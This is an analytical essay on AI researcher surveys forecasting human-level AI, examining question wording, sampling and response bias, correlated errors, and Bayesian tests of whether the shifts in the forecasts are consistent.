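These effects suggest that most researchers have no forecast until someone asks for one, and that they then build an answer from whatever the wording brings to mind. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents reported having thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree, but still merges the HLMI and FAOL answers. Grace and colleagues themselves count the wording effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

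AI Impacts also argues that it can accurately report changes over time because its survey questions stay almost identical. If the wording biases answers by the same amount in every round, the bias doesn't affect the difference between rounds. AI Impacts tested the questions by having people think aloud while answering them, found that answers depended on wording, and has kept all the versions in every round since.

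This defense works only if the error stays about the same. The horizons from the four rounds allow a rough check:

| Round | HLMI horizon | FAOL horizon | FAOL divided by HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 years | 122 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 37 years | 142 years | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 24 years | 93 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 18 years | 74 years | 4.1 |

Since 2022, the FAOL horizon has been about four times the HLMI horizon in every round. Between 2022 and 2023 both became about 35% shorter, with HLMI falling by 13 years and FAOL by 49. Two separate groups answered these questions, which produce very different dates, so the matching proportional drop probably reflects a real change in opinion about AI. The form of the question can't explain the drop, because even the 2023 form that gave the later date put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022.

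The 2016 and 2022 rounds fit the defense less well. The HLMI and FAOL dates moved in opposite directions between those rounds, so someone relying on constant wording would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two questions. The samples were small (97 people answered about FAOL in 2016 and 202 in 2022), and chance may explain much of the difference. The meaning of a constant question can also change. A researcher who had used ChatGPT by 2023 may have understood "unaided machines" quite differently from a researcher in 2016.

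Asking the same people twice is a more direct way to test whether forecasts are stable. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 people from the 2016 survey, who gave a later date the second time, but the group was so small that the change could be due to chance. Even if the group result had stayed the same, individual forecasts could have changed, with some moving much earlier and others much later.

The evidence best fits the view that researchers have something between a settled forecast and no opinion. They seem to have a general sense of how quickly AI is advancing, which has shifted a great deal since 2022, and the date they derive from it depends on how the question is worded. If so, the recent change in the survey dates deserves much more confidence than any single date.

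### Dates from other surveys

When results differ between surveys, the difference may come from the wording of the questions. Three well-known surveys, for example, use HLMI or a similar abbreviation for quite different targets.

| Survey | What machines must do | Must they be cheaper? | Form of question | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most human professions at least as well as a typical human | No | Years only | 2040 |
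| ESPAI, 2016 | Every task better than human workers | Yes | Both | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | No | Both | 2060 |

Müller and Bostrom later thought it might have been better to say what "most" meant in their definition, and whether it referred to most professions or to the professions that most working people do. The two can differ a lot, since a few common jobs employ a large share of workers. One expert also objected to being unable to say what a "typical human" is.

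With the later ESPAI rounds included, the dates in order are 2040, 2061, 2060, 2059, 2047 and 2042. The jump from 2040 to 2061 could have occurred without any experts changing their minds, because the first two surveys differed in four ways that could each have moved the date. The 2016 survey asked about a much harder target. Müller and Bostrom only had people name years, which gives earlier dates than the other form of the question. They also reported the median individual answer, whereas AI Impacts averaged curves, and the two surveys drew on different kinds of experts.

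Zhang and colleagues reviewed 19 earlier surveys and found that most combined forecasts had fallen between 2035 and 2050, but that since 2016 most had fallen between 2040 and 2070. Part of that shift may reflect harder questions, since the strict ESPAI definition also dates from 2016.

Zhang and colleagues also describe expert views as stable between 2016 and 2019, because the forecast date moved only from 2058 to 2060 when they analyzed both surveys in the same way. But their definition was easier to meet than ESPAI's, so if respondents took the difference into account, a nearly unchanged date would mean that they had come to expect slower progress. The 49 repeat respondents, who answered the original ESPAI question, gave the much later date of 2076. This is consistent with the harder target, but they also differed from the new respondents, so we can't tell from this comparison how much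 the definition contributed.

The same group gives different dates for different targets. In the 2009 poll by Baum and the Goertzels, the 50% date was 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Separate surveys can agree quite well when they ask about the same target. In 2017, Toby Walsh asked other experts a question almost identical to ESPAI's, and the median date was 2061 among AI researchers and 2065 among roboticists, compared with 2057 in the 2016 ESPAI round.

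## Who answers, and how many independent opinions they represent

ESPAI's forecasts come from people who published at particular venues in the year before each survey. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added a third, ICLR, along with two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Every listed author of a paper qualifies, whether a professor or a doctoral student.

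With this rule, AI Impacts doesn't have to decide who counts as an expert, a decision that could favor people who share its views. But authors at these venues differ from AI experts in general, and the rule leaves out many people whose forecasts readers might want.

### Authors, lab staff and forecasters

Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey's researchers warn of this because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. The missing people may well expect faster progress. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D* (2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, found academics more skeptical of explosive growth than staff at leading labs. Lab staff know more about unreleased models, but many also have a financial interest in high expectations, so it isn't obvious whose forecasts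 deserve more trust.

The invited authors aren't specialists in forecasting either. Grace and colleagues warn that these respondents may lack general forecasting skills and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI progress. Superforecasters are chosen for their strong record in forecasting tournaments, but they usually know less about AI. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a post on an investment blog, summarizes a study in which Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues gave the same scenarios for 2030 to 38 superforecasters and 52 AI industry and policy specialists. The superforecasters leaned toward slower progress than the specialists did.

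### Invitations and replies

| Round | Venues | Invitations | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 2 | about 4,270 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 6 | 20,066, of which 18,459 arrived | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | 6 | 19,874 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analyzed | 10% |

AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent. Its 2023 response rate was 15% excluding invitations that failed to arrive, and 14% including them.

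Low response rates are normal for surveys of this size. In an October 2025 reply to critics, Katja Grace of AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and predicts about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The growing invitation list may therefore explain some of the decline since 2016, but not the drop between 2023 and 2024, when the list stayed about the same size.

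*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a broader population. It covered people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, including researchers from other fields who apply AI or study its social effects. The team emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, and offered no payment. Of those emailed, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 remained in the analysis.

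Those numbers give a response rate of 7.6%, 5.3% or 4.3%, depending on who is counted. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, while Grace uses 4% to argue that ESPAI, at 15%, has the stronger method. It is fairer to count only people who reached the end of each survey, which gives about 5% for O'Donovan and colleagues and a still much higher 14% for the 2023 ESPAI. Grace also objects that O'Donovan and colleagues excluded 20% of completed surveys, but AI Impacts itself later removed 23% of its 2024 responses because it had invited those people by mistake.

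O'Donovan and colleagues make the more basic objection that ESPAI, by asking researchers for probabilities, treats them as having special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Their own survey was about attitudes, so it doesn't provide an alternative date for HLMI. Only 3% of their respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. This doesn't contradict ESPAI's risk figures, because someone can give human extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

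### Whether non-respondents would give different dates

A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. If R is the response rate, the error in an average is

error = (1 − R) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

Suppose that the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and that non-respondents would have given it 40%. With a response rate of 15%, the average for all the invited authors would be 41.5%, which is 8.5 percentage points below the survey average. The combined curve probably rises by about a point a year just after 2047, so the median date for all the invited authors would be perhaps eight to ten years later. Doubling the response rate would reduce the error only to 7 points if the difference between the two groups stayed the same.

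Participation was uneven in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh reports that 64% of the delegates from one AGI conference answered it, compared with 31% of everyone invited. By these figures, the delegates were about a fifth of the people invited but 42% of those who replied. The delegates also came from the part of the field that gave the earliest dates, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the list of the 100 most-cited AI authors.

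Critics suspect a similar bias in ESPAI. Commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader named lilly argued that many researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that lilly hadn't estimated the size of the bias, and doubted that it made the results much less valuable. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggests a bias toward alarm. These objections are about risk, but a similar one applies to dates. Researchers who think human-level AI is a silly topic may be less willing to spend 15 minutes on the survey, and they would presumably give late dates or answer "never".

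Grace's reply of October 2025 describes several precautions. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts sent an advance notice and many reminders. It also offered each participant $50, after a pilot study in which it promised payment to 1,003 researchers and none to another 1,003. Early versions of the 2022 invitation got replies from 8% or 9% of recipients, and several reminders raised the rate to about 17%.

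About 95% of the people who answered any question in the 2023 survey reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even the question they skipped most often, about when the job of AI researcher could be automated, had a 90% response rate. This is good evidence that particular questions did not cause many respondents to quit, but we can learn little from it about the 85% who never answered anything.

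Grace's strongest evidence is about risk, not dates. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so that figure isn't the product of people with a special interest in AI risk. Grace's reply doesn't include the same test for HLMI dates. The vague invitation also protects the date estimates less, because recipients who read "the future of AI progress" wouldn't know about the risk questions but would know that the survey is about how AI will advance.

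In one demographic check, researchers who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for this would make the survey's forecast date for HLMI earlier, though probably not by much. For example, if 40% of the invited researchers had studied in Asia, they would make up about 34% of respondents. If they also gave HLMI a chance of arriving by 2047 that was 20 percentage points higher than everyone else's, restoring their full share would raise the average by only 1.3 percentage points.

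Senior researchers were also underrepresented in 2023, when authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to views on extremely bad outcomes, but this again checks answers about risk, not timelines. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, respondents were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to be academics. If researchers in industry expect faster progress, their underrepresentation makes the survey's forecast date too late.

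The measured differences suggest, if anything, that the invited authors as a whole would have given an earlier date than the published one. Critics worry about an unmeasured difference in attitude, which could easily be larger, and correcting for it would make the date later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also mentions that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Demographic checks can't rule this out, because two researchers with the same career and education may differ in how seriously they take HLMI.

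A smaller survey with much higher payments could settle the matter, as lilly suggested. Grace agrees that AI Impacts could pay some people much more than $50 and estimate the effect. AI Impacts spends about $100,000 on payments, which would be enough to offer $500 each to 200 randomly chosen authors. Researchers' probabilities for HLMI within 20 years have a standard deviation of about 35 points, so the average of 200 answers would have a standard error of 35/√200, or about 2.5 points. If nearly all 200 replied, their average would be more accurate than the average of thousands of answers with a hidden bias of 8.5 points.

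### New opinions or new respondents

The forecast date can move between rounds even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a field has two camps, and one gives HLMI a 70% chance by 2047 while the other gives it 30%. If each camp supplies half of the respondents, the average is 50%. If the first camp supplies 70% of the respondents in the next round, the average rises to 58%.

The makeup of ESPAI's sample changed most obviously in 2023, when AI Impacts expanded the survey from two venues to six. The HLMI date moved more than a decade earlier in the same round. But Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the expansion is unlikely to explain much of the shift. The further five-year shift in 2024 is harder to interpret because, although the venues were the same, the response rate fell by about a third. A small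 change in who replied could account for some of that shift.

Turnover in the field itself can also move the forecast date. Many people who published in 2023 had not published in 2021, and some chose AI as a career because of its recent success. If these newcomers expect HLMI sooner than established researchers do, a perfect survey of all authors would correctly show the field's forecast moving earlier, even if no individual had changed their mind.

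To find out whether individuals change their minds, researchers have to ask the same people again. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016. They got 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable earlier answers.

A change of respondents can't explain the shift in this group's median date from 2062 to 2076, but the shift was not statistically significant and could be chance. The group also differed slightly from the full 2016 sample. Only 14% of those who replied again had done their undergraduate studies in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. People who studied in Asia tended to give earlier dates, which may be why the 49 had a median of 2062 in 2016, when the full sample's was 2058.

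A repeated panel can detect a change with fewer people than separate samples need, because each person's lasting optimism or pessimism cancels out. If n people answer twice, the variance of the average change is

2σ²(1 − c) / n

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers in each round and c is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. With two separate samples of n people, the variance is 2σ²/n. If c were 0.6, a panel of 49 would measure change as precisely as two separate samples of about 122 people each.

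Only a panel can reveal individual changes that cancel out in the average, or show who changes their forecasts, such as whether people with the latest dates revise them most. LEAP surveys its panel monthly, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). But panel members drop out, newcomers to the field are missing unless the organizers add them, and people who answer the same questions repeatedly may start to think about them differently from their colleagues.

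### Shared errors among respondents

Even if everyone invited had replied, the survey would provide less evidence about AI than the number of respondents suggests. Respondents read many of the same papers, use the same models and follow the same news. AI Impacts invites all of each paper's authors, so some respondents work in the same laboratory. Its invitations also link to earlier surveys, which may move respondents' forecasts toward the dates published there.

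Suppose that each respondent's error has a personal part, which mostly averages out, and a part shared by everyone, which doesn't. If all respondents' errors have the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For n fully independent people it would be σ²/n. Comparing the two gives the effective number of independent opinions:

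effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 had a correlation of 0.3, the respondents would represent 2,778 / (1 + 2,777 × 0.3) = 2,778 / 834.1, or about 3.3, independent opinions. Their average would be only about as accurate as the average of three or four people whose errors were unrelated.

| Correlation r | Effective number, 352 respondents | Effective number, 2,778 respondents |
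|---|---|---|
| 0 | 352 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 78 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

As the number of respondents n grows, the effective number of independent opinions approaches a ceiling of 1/r, where r is the correlation between respondents' errors. If r is 0.3, the 2023 survey is hardly more informative about the arrival of HLMI than the 2016 survey, although it had almost eight times as many respondents. If individual forecasts typically missed by 20 years, the average of 2,778 answers would typically miss by about five months with independent errors, but by 11 years with r at 0.3.

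This calculation applies to forecasts of AI, not to measurements of opinion. For learning what published AI researchers believe, 2,778 answers are better than 352, provided that non-response doesn't distort the results.

The value r = 0.3 is an assumption chosen to illustrate the effect. The true value can't be estimated from the survey answers alone, because an error that everyone shares moves all the answers together and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Wide disagreement doesn't prove that r is low, because even at r = 0.3, personal errors would make up 70% of the variance.

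To estimate r, researchers would need many forecasts by similar people on questions that have since been settled. They could then compare the error of the group's average forecast with individual members' errors. r is high if the average misses by almost as much as a typical member does, and low if it misses by much less. The questions would also have to cover different subjects and periods, because one surprise, such as the rapid improvement of language models after 2022, can make dozens of forecasts wrong in the same direction.

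If r is anywhere near 0.3, inviting more authors from the same conferences would barely improve the forecast's accuracy. Adding people with different sources of error would help more. Suppose AI Impacts also surveyed a large group of economists whose errors correlated at 0.3 with one another but only 0.1 with the AI authors' errors. If both groups were equally accurate and had equal weight, the effective number of independent opinions would rise from 3.3 to 5.

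## When a consistent forecaster's dates can move

Between 2016 and 2024, the ESPAI median date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier. A shift of that size does not prove that the earlier forecasts were careless. Probability theory limits how a consistent forecaster's probability for a fixed event can change, but that limit does not apply to the median dates that surveys publish.

### The rule for probabilities

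Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and is waiting to see next year's AI models. The researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that the models will be impressive, and would then raise the probability to 71%. Otherwise the researcher would lower it to 41%. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the average later probability is

0.3 × 71% + 0.7 × 41% = 50%

which is the same as the present probability. This is no coincidence. Let A be the event and let E₁ to Eₙ be the possible pieces of evidence, exactly one of which the forecaster will receive. A forecaster who conditionalizes responds to evidence Eᵢ by adopting P(A | Eᵢ), the probability they already gave A on the supposition that Eᵢ is true. Their expected later probability is then

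P(E₁) · P(A | E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) · P(A | Eₙ) = P(A and E₁) + … + P(A and Eₙ) = P(A)

A consistent forecaster's probability for an event is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value, given present information, equals its present value. A forecaster who gives event A a 50% probability today but expects to give it 60% on average next year is inconsistent and should move to 60% now.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this in 2023 to people who became much more worried about AI after using GPT-4. The change makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon. But people who expect the next model to be very capable, and know that it will worry them, should be worried already.

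The rule doesn't require rises and falls to be equally likely. The researcher in the example is 70% sure that the probability will fall, which is consistent because a rise, though less likely, would be larger. Many small changes in the same direction are therefore not enough to show that a forecaster has made an error.

### Trusting a future self

In the 1984 paper *Belief and the Will*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a closely related principle, known as reflection. If P₀ is a person's present probability and P₁ their later one, then

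P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x

The forecaster should give A a probability of x now, on the supposition that they will later give it x. Averaging over all possible values of x gives the martingale rule.

One defense of reflection is that people who violate it can end up making a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI by 2050 a 40% chance today and is sure to give it 60% next year. Today they would sell a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if HLMI arrives by 2050. Next year they would buy it back for $60, losing $20 whether or not HLMI arrives by then.

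The usual objection is that a future self may know less, or think less clearly, than the present one. Someone who had soup for lunch today may be only 30% sure of it in a year, but that is no reason to doubt it now. Similarly, if a person knows that a drug will convince them tomorrow that they can fly, they should not start believing it tonight. Spohn (2023) adds cases of tiredness, brainwashing and prejudice, and treats the future self as an expert only when it is better informed. In a reply to critics, van Fraassen (1995) noted that most of their examples resembled the case of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgment.

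*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) proposes that people should obey reflection only if they are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. Few forecasters can be certain of that, but a small risk of error allows only a small departure from reflection. If there is a 5% chance that a forecaster's later probability will differ from the one that correct updating would give, the expected later probability can differ from the present one by at most five percentage points.

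These exceptions matter for AI forecasts. A researcher who expects a future product launch to make them raise their probability of HLMI further than the evidence justifies should not raise it in advance. The rule also covers only one person's beliefs over time, so a researcher who thinks survey respondents are wrong can consistently predict that next year's respondents will give a higher probability than this year's.

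The philosopher Kevin Dorst goes further and argues that even rational updating can break the martingale rule. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this and describes one of Dorst's examples. A student gives a 50% chance to the claim that abortion is wrong and a 50% chance to the claim that guns increase safety, and treats the two as independent. The student therefore gives a 50% chance that the claims are both true or both false. But the student also knows that almost everyone ends up either a Republican who accepts both or a Democrat who rejects both. If the student ends up 90% sure of both claims, or 90% sure that both are false, and still treats them as independent, the probability that they match becomes

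0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

in either case. Dorst thinks that such a foreseeable rise can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous. The more ordinary reading is that the student expects to be influenced by something other than evidence, which would make this another case like the Sirens.

### Why median dates can move predictably

Suppose that in 2030 a forecaster thinks HLMI has the same chance h of arriving in every year until it arrives. The median date is 20 years away if

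(1 − h)²⁰ = 0.5

which gives a yearly chance of about 3.4%. In 2030 the median date is 2050. If HLMI hasn't arrived by 2040, the forecaster faces the same yearly chance as before, so the median date is now 2060. HLMI can stay 20 years away indefinitely without the forecaster ever making a mistake.

The probability for a fixed date still obeys the martingale rule:

| Situation in 2040 | How likely this looked in 2030 | Chance of HLMI by 2050, as of 2040 |
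|---|---|---|
| HLMI has arrived | 29.3% | 100% |
| HLMI has not arrived | 70.7% | 29.3% |

The average is 0.293 × 100% + 0.707 × 29.3%, or 50%, exactly what the forecaster gave in 2030.

The median date fails the same check. If HLMI arrives before 2040, it arrives around 2035 on average. If it doesn't, the forecaster's median date in 2040 is 2060. Weighted by their probabilities, these dates average about 2053, three years later than the median date given in 2030. The mean arrival date passes the check, since it is about 2059 in 2030 and also averages about 2059 across the two cases in 2040. But surveys can't use the mean when some respondents answer "never".

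A known, constant yearly chance is a simplification. A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly chance would treat each year without HLMI as evidence that the chance is low, so their horizon would lengthen over time.

Waiting can also make an event seem less likely overall but more likely to happen soon. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe a tourist who reaches a bus stop at 11:30 p.m. The tourist knows that 60% of the city's routes still run at this hour. If this one does, the bus will come before midnight and is equally likely to arrive in any of the six five-minute intervals. With n intervals and an initial probability L₀ that the bus is running, the probabilities after i intervals without a bus are

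- chance that the bus comes at all: L₀ · (n − i) / (n − i · L₀)
- chance that it comes in the next interval: L₀ / (n − i · L₀)

| Time, with no bus so far | Bus comes by midnight | Bus comes in the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | 60% | 10% |
| 11:35 | 56% | 11% |
| 11:45 | 43% | 14% |
| 11:55 | 20% | 20% |

A researcher who believes current methods will produce HLMI either within thirty years or never is in a similar position. Each year without HLMI makes it less likely to arrive at all, but more likely to arrive in the following year. The median date still doesn't get earlier. At 11:30 the tourist's median time is 11:55, and by 11:45 the tourist has no median time, because the chance that the bus will come has fallen below 50%.

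### Surveys happen only before arrival

AI Impacts can ask when HLMI will arrive only while it hasn't arrived. The series of surveys therefore never includes the case in which the probability jumps to 100%, and the forecasts in the remaining cases don't average to the original forecast.

A story by the philosopher Alan Hájek, retold in Pruss (2023), shows the effect. A cable technician will come some time after 8 a.m. and no later than 4 p.m., and the customer thinks that morning and afternoon are equally likely. There is sure to be a moment after 8 a.m. when the technician hasn't come yet. By then the customer will have ruled out a little of the morning and none of the afternoon, so the afternoon will seem more likely. If all times are equally likely, a customer who is still waiting at 8:30 should put the probability of an afternoon visit at 53.3%. The martingale rule still holds because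 there was a 6.25% chance that the technician would come by 8:30, which would have reduced that probability to zero. The rise by 8:30 is certain only if we limit ourselves to cases where the technician hasn't come by then.

For HLMI, let p be the probability of arrival by some fixed date, and q the probability of arrival before the next survey. Let x be the average probability that the forecaster will give at the next survey if HLMI hasn't arrived. By the martingale rule,

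p = q × 100% + (1 − q) × x

and therefore

x = (p − q) / (1 − q)

This is lower than p unless q is zero or p is 100%. In 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years, by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. If HLMI had not arrived by 2025, the probability for 2061 should on average have fallen to

(0.5 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 44%

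This treats the group as a single forecaster. If every respondent updates separately and AI Impacts averages the results again, the fall may be smaller. Suppose one respondent gives 20% by 2025 and 90% by 2061, while another gives 0% and 10%. Their averages, 10% and 50%, match the 2016 survey. After an uneventful wait until 2025, the first respondent gives 87.5% for 2061 and the second still gives 10%, so the average is about 49%. The average still falls, because waiting can't raise anyone's probability for a fixed date.

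The expected effect on median dates is easier to compare with the surveys. A Weibull curve can pass through both a survey's 10% and 50% dates. Removing the part of the curve for the years that have passed shows what the next survey would have found if a single forecaster had learned only that HLMI hadn't arrived. The actual dates for the three surveys come from Grace and colleagues.

| | 10% date | 50% date |
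|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | 2025 | 2061 |
| Expected in 2022 from waiting alone | about 2030 | about 2065 |
| 2022 survey | 2029 | 2060 |
| Expected in 2023 from waiting alone | about 2030 | about 2061 |
| 2023 survey | 2027 | 2047 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the 10% date moved four years later, almost as much as waiting alone would predict. The median date stayed about the same instead of moving four years later, so researchers had apparently become slightly more optimistic about the pace of AI. A reader who saw only the median dates could easily have concluded that nothing had changed. Forecasts for individual tasks also fit this pattern. Of the 18 tasks AI Impacts asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and 3 had earlier ones.

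Waiting explains none of the change after 2022. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, fourteen months of waiting should have moved the median date about a year later, but it moved thirteen years earlier. In the 2024 survey, it was another five years earlier.

### News, earlier mistakes and new respondents

Some of the shift may have come from real surprises. Grace and colleagues mention the launch of ChatGPT, two widely publicized open letters about AI safety and the first government moves toward regulation, all between the 2022 survey and the end of 2023. Only ChatGPT was direct evidence about what machines could do, though the letters may have influenced researchers who respected their signers.

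Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less than the HLMI forecast. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year earlier. Most of these tasks were already less than ten years away, so they had less room to move, but a one-year shift is still proportionally smaller than the 35% cut in the HLMI horizon. Researchers seem to have changed their views about how far the same progress would eventually go more than their views about what AI would do in the next few years.

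Researchers in the later surveys were also no more likely to report that their own area was speeding up. In 2016, 67% of respondents recalled faster progress in the second half of their time in the area than in the first half, compared with 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023.

Earlier mistakes could also plausibly explain the change in dates. Large language models were improving quickly well before the summer of 2022, and GPT-3 had been available for two years by then. A researcher who paid little attention to them until ChatGPT became famous was correcting an old error in 2023 as well as responding to news. We can't separate the two from the survey results, since both produce the same earlier date. AI Impacts could learn more by asking respondents beforehand how likely they think a particular advance is within two years, and what median date they would give if it happened. A researcher who thinks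 the advance is likely, and who would move their date much earlier if it happened, should already be giving an earlier date.

New respondents could change a survey's result without any news or mistakes, because the martingale rule does not apply to forecasts from different people. This was probably a minor factor in the 2023 shift.

The shift also looks smaller when measured in probability rather than years. The 2023 curve reached 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, so it was probably around 60% in 2061, when the 2016 curve reached 50%. A consistent forecaster can easily move ten percentage points in seven years. The median date moved so far because the curve is fairly flat in the middle, where a small change in probability corresponds to many years.

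### Testing whether beliefs move too much

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) introduces a test of consistency that doesn't require knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. It checks whether people who keep changing their minds are, on average, getting closer to certainty, as consistent forecasters should.

If π is the forecaster's probability for an event, its movement over a series of forecasts is the sum of the squared changes:

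movement = (π₁ − π₀)² + (π₂ − π₁)² + …

Uncertainty at any time is π(1 − π), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The reduction in uncertainty is the starting value minus the final one. For a single change from π₀ to π₁, some algebra gives

movement − reduction = (2π₀ − 1)(π₀ − π₁)

The expected value of π₁ is π₀ by the martingale rule, so the expected value of the right-hand side is zero. Expected movement must therefore equal expected uncertainty reduction, regardless of how the evidence arrives.

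The forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance passes this test. From 2030 to 2040, the probability for 2050 either rises from 50% to 100%, a movement of 0.25, or falls to 29.3%, a movement of 0.043. The average movement, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.104. Uncertainty starts at 0.25 and ends at either zero or 0.207, with a weighted average of 0.146, so the average reduction is also 0.104.

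Too much movement suggests that the forecaster overreacts to new evidence or forgets old evidence, while too little suggests that they underreact or tend to see every new fact as confirming what they already believe. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their beliefs moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal after the researchers filtered out brief fluctuations.

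For ESPAI, suppose that the aggregate probability of HLMI by 2061 was 50% in 2016, 51% in 2022, 60% in 2023 and 65% in 2024. These are illustrative values that roughly fit the published median dates. The movement is

0.01² + 0.09² + 0.05² = 0.0107

and the reduction in uncertainty is 0.25 − 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.0225. The probability has moved less than the test would predict, if anything, but the comparison means almost nothing. The two quantities need to match only on average, and Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only on data with a total movement of at least 3. It would take about 280 series like this one to reach that.

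Four surveys are also too few for other reasons. They give only three changes, and the change from 2016 to 2022 contributes nothing because it starts at 50%, where 2π₀ − 1 is zero. A single series with little movement is never enough to show inconsistency. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a candidate who will lose an election after any gaffe and has the same small chance of making one each day. If the candidate starts with a 50% chance of avoiding a gaffe and does avoid one, an observer's probability of a win rises slightly every day until it reaches 100%. The total movement over 100 days is only about 0.003, even though the observer was right to move in the same direction every time.

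The published dates can't replace probabilities in this test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of expected values, such as expected arrival dates, can swing by any amount and some consistent forecaster would still be likely to produce it. A swing is suspicious only if it is large compared with how uncertain the forecaster was beforehand. Probabilities have that scale built in because they can't go below 0% or above 100%.

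*The diachronic Bayesian* (2025) treats testing a forecaster's changing beliefs as betting at the forecaster's own probabilities. By those probabilities, the tester should not expect to gain, and has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 without going into debt. A tester who manages it therefore has good evidence against the forecaster. On the illustrative ESPAI numbers, a tester who bought tickets on HLMI by 2061 at 50 cents in 2016 could have sold them for 65 cents in 2024, multiplying the stake by 1.3. With a consistent forecaster, the chance of ever doing that well could be as high as 77%.

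A panel could supply much better data than ESPAI. If LEAP's organizers asked the same several hundred experts many times for the probabilities of the same dated events, they could run the test on each person's own beliefs and include many questions that resolve within a few years.

### Averages that drift although every expert is consistent

Even with a fixed panel of perfectly consistent experts, the average forecast might move in a direction an outsider could predict. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

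Suppose two experts both start at 50% for some event. Each then sees a separate piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, whether or not the other's does. If both pieces point toward the event, both experts say 70%, and so does their average. Once they share what they have seen, each has two independent reasons to expect the event. The odds start at 1 to 1, and each piece of evidence multiplies them by 7/3:

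1 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9

This is a probability of 49/58, or about 84%. Anyone who knows how the experts got their evidence and sees that both are at 70% can predict that their average will rise by about 14 points when they talk.

Neither expert could have predicted the rise. At 70%, the first expert thinks there is a 58% chance that the second has favorable evidence, which would raise the probability to about 84%, and a 42% chance that the evidence is unfavorable, which would bring it back to 50%. The weighted average is 70%, so the expert obeys the martingale rule. The outsider can predict the rise only because they have seen both forecasts.

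When experts share separate evidence, their average forecast moves further from their starting probability, which need not be 50%. If two experts started at 20% and separate evidence raised each to 50%, sharing it would raise both to 80%. So an aggregate forecast of 50% for HLMI by 2047 could be too low if researchers started with low probabilities and each raised them for different reasons.

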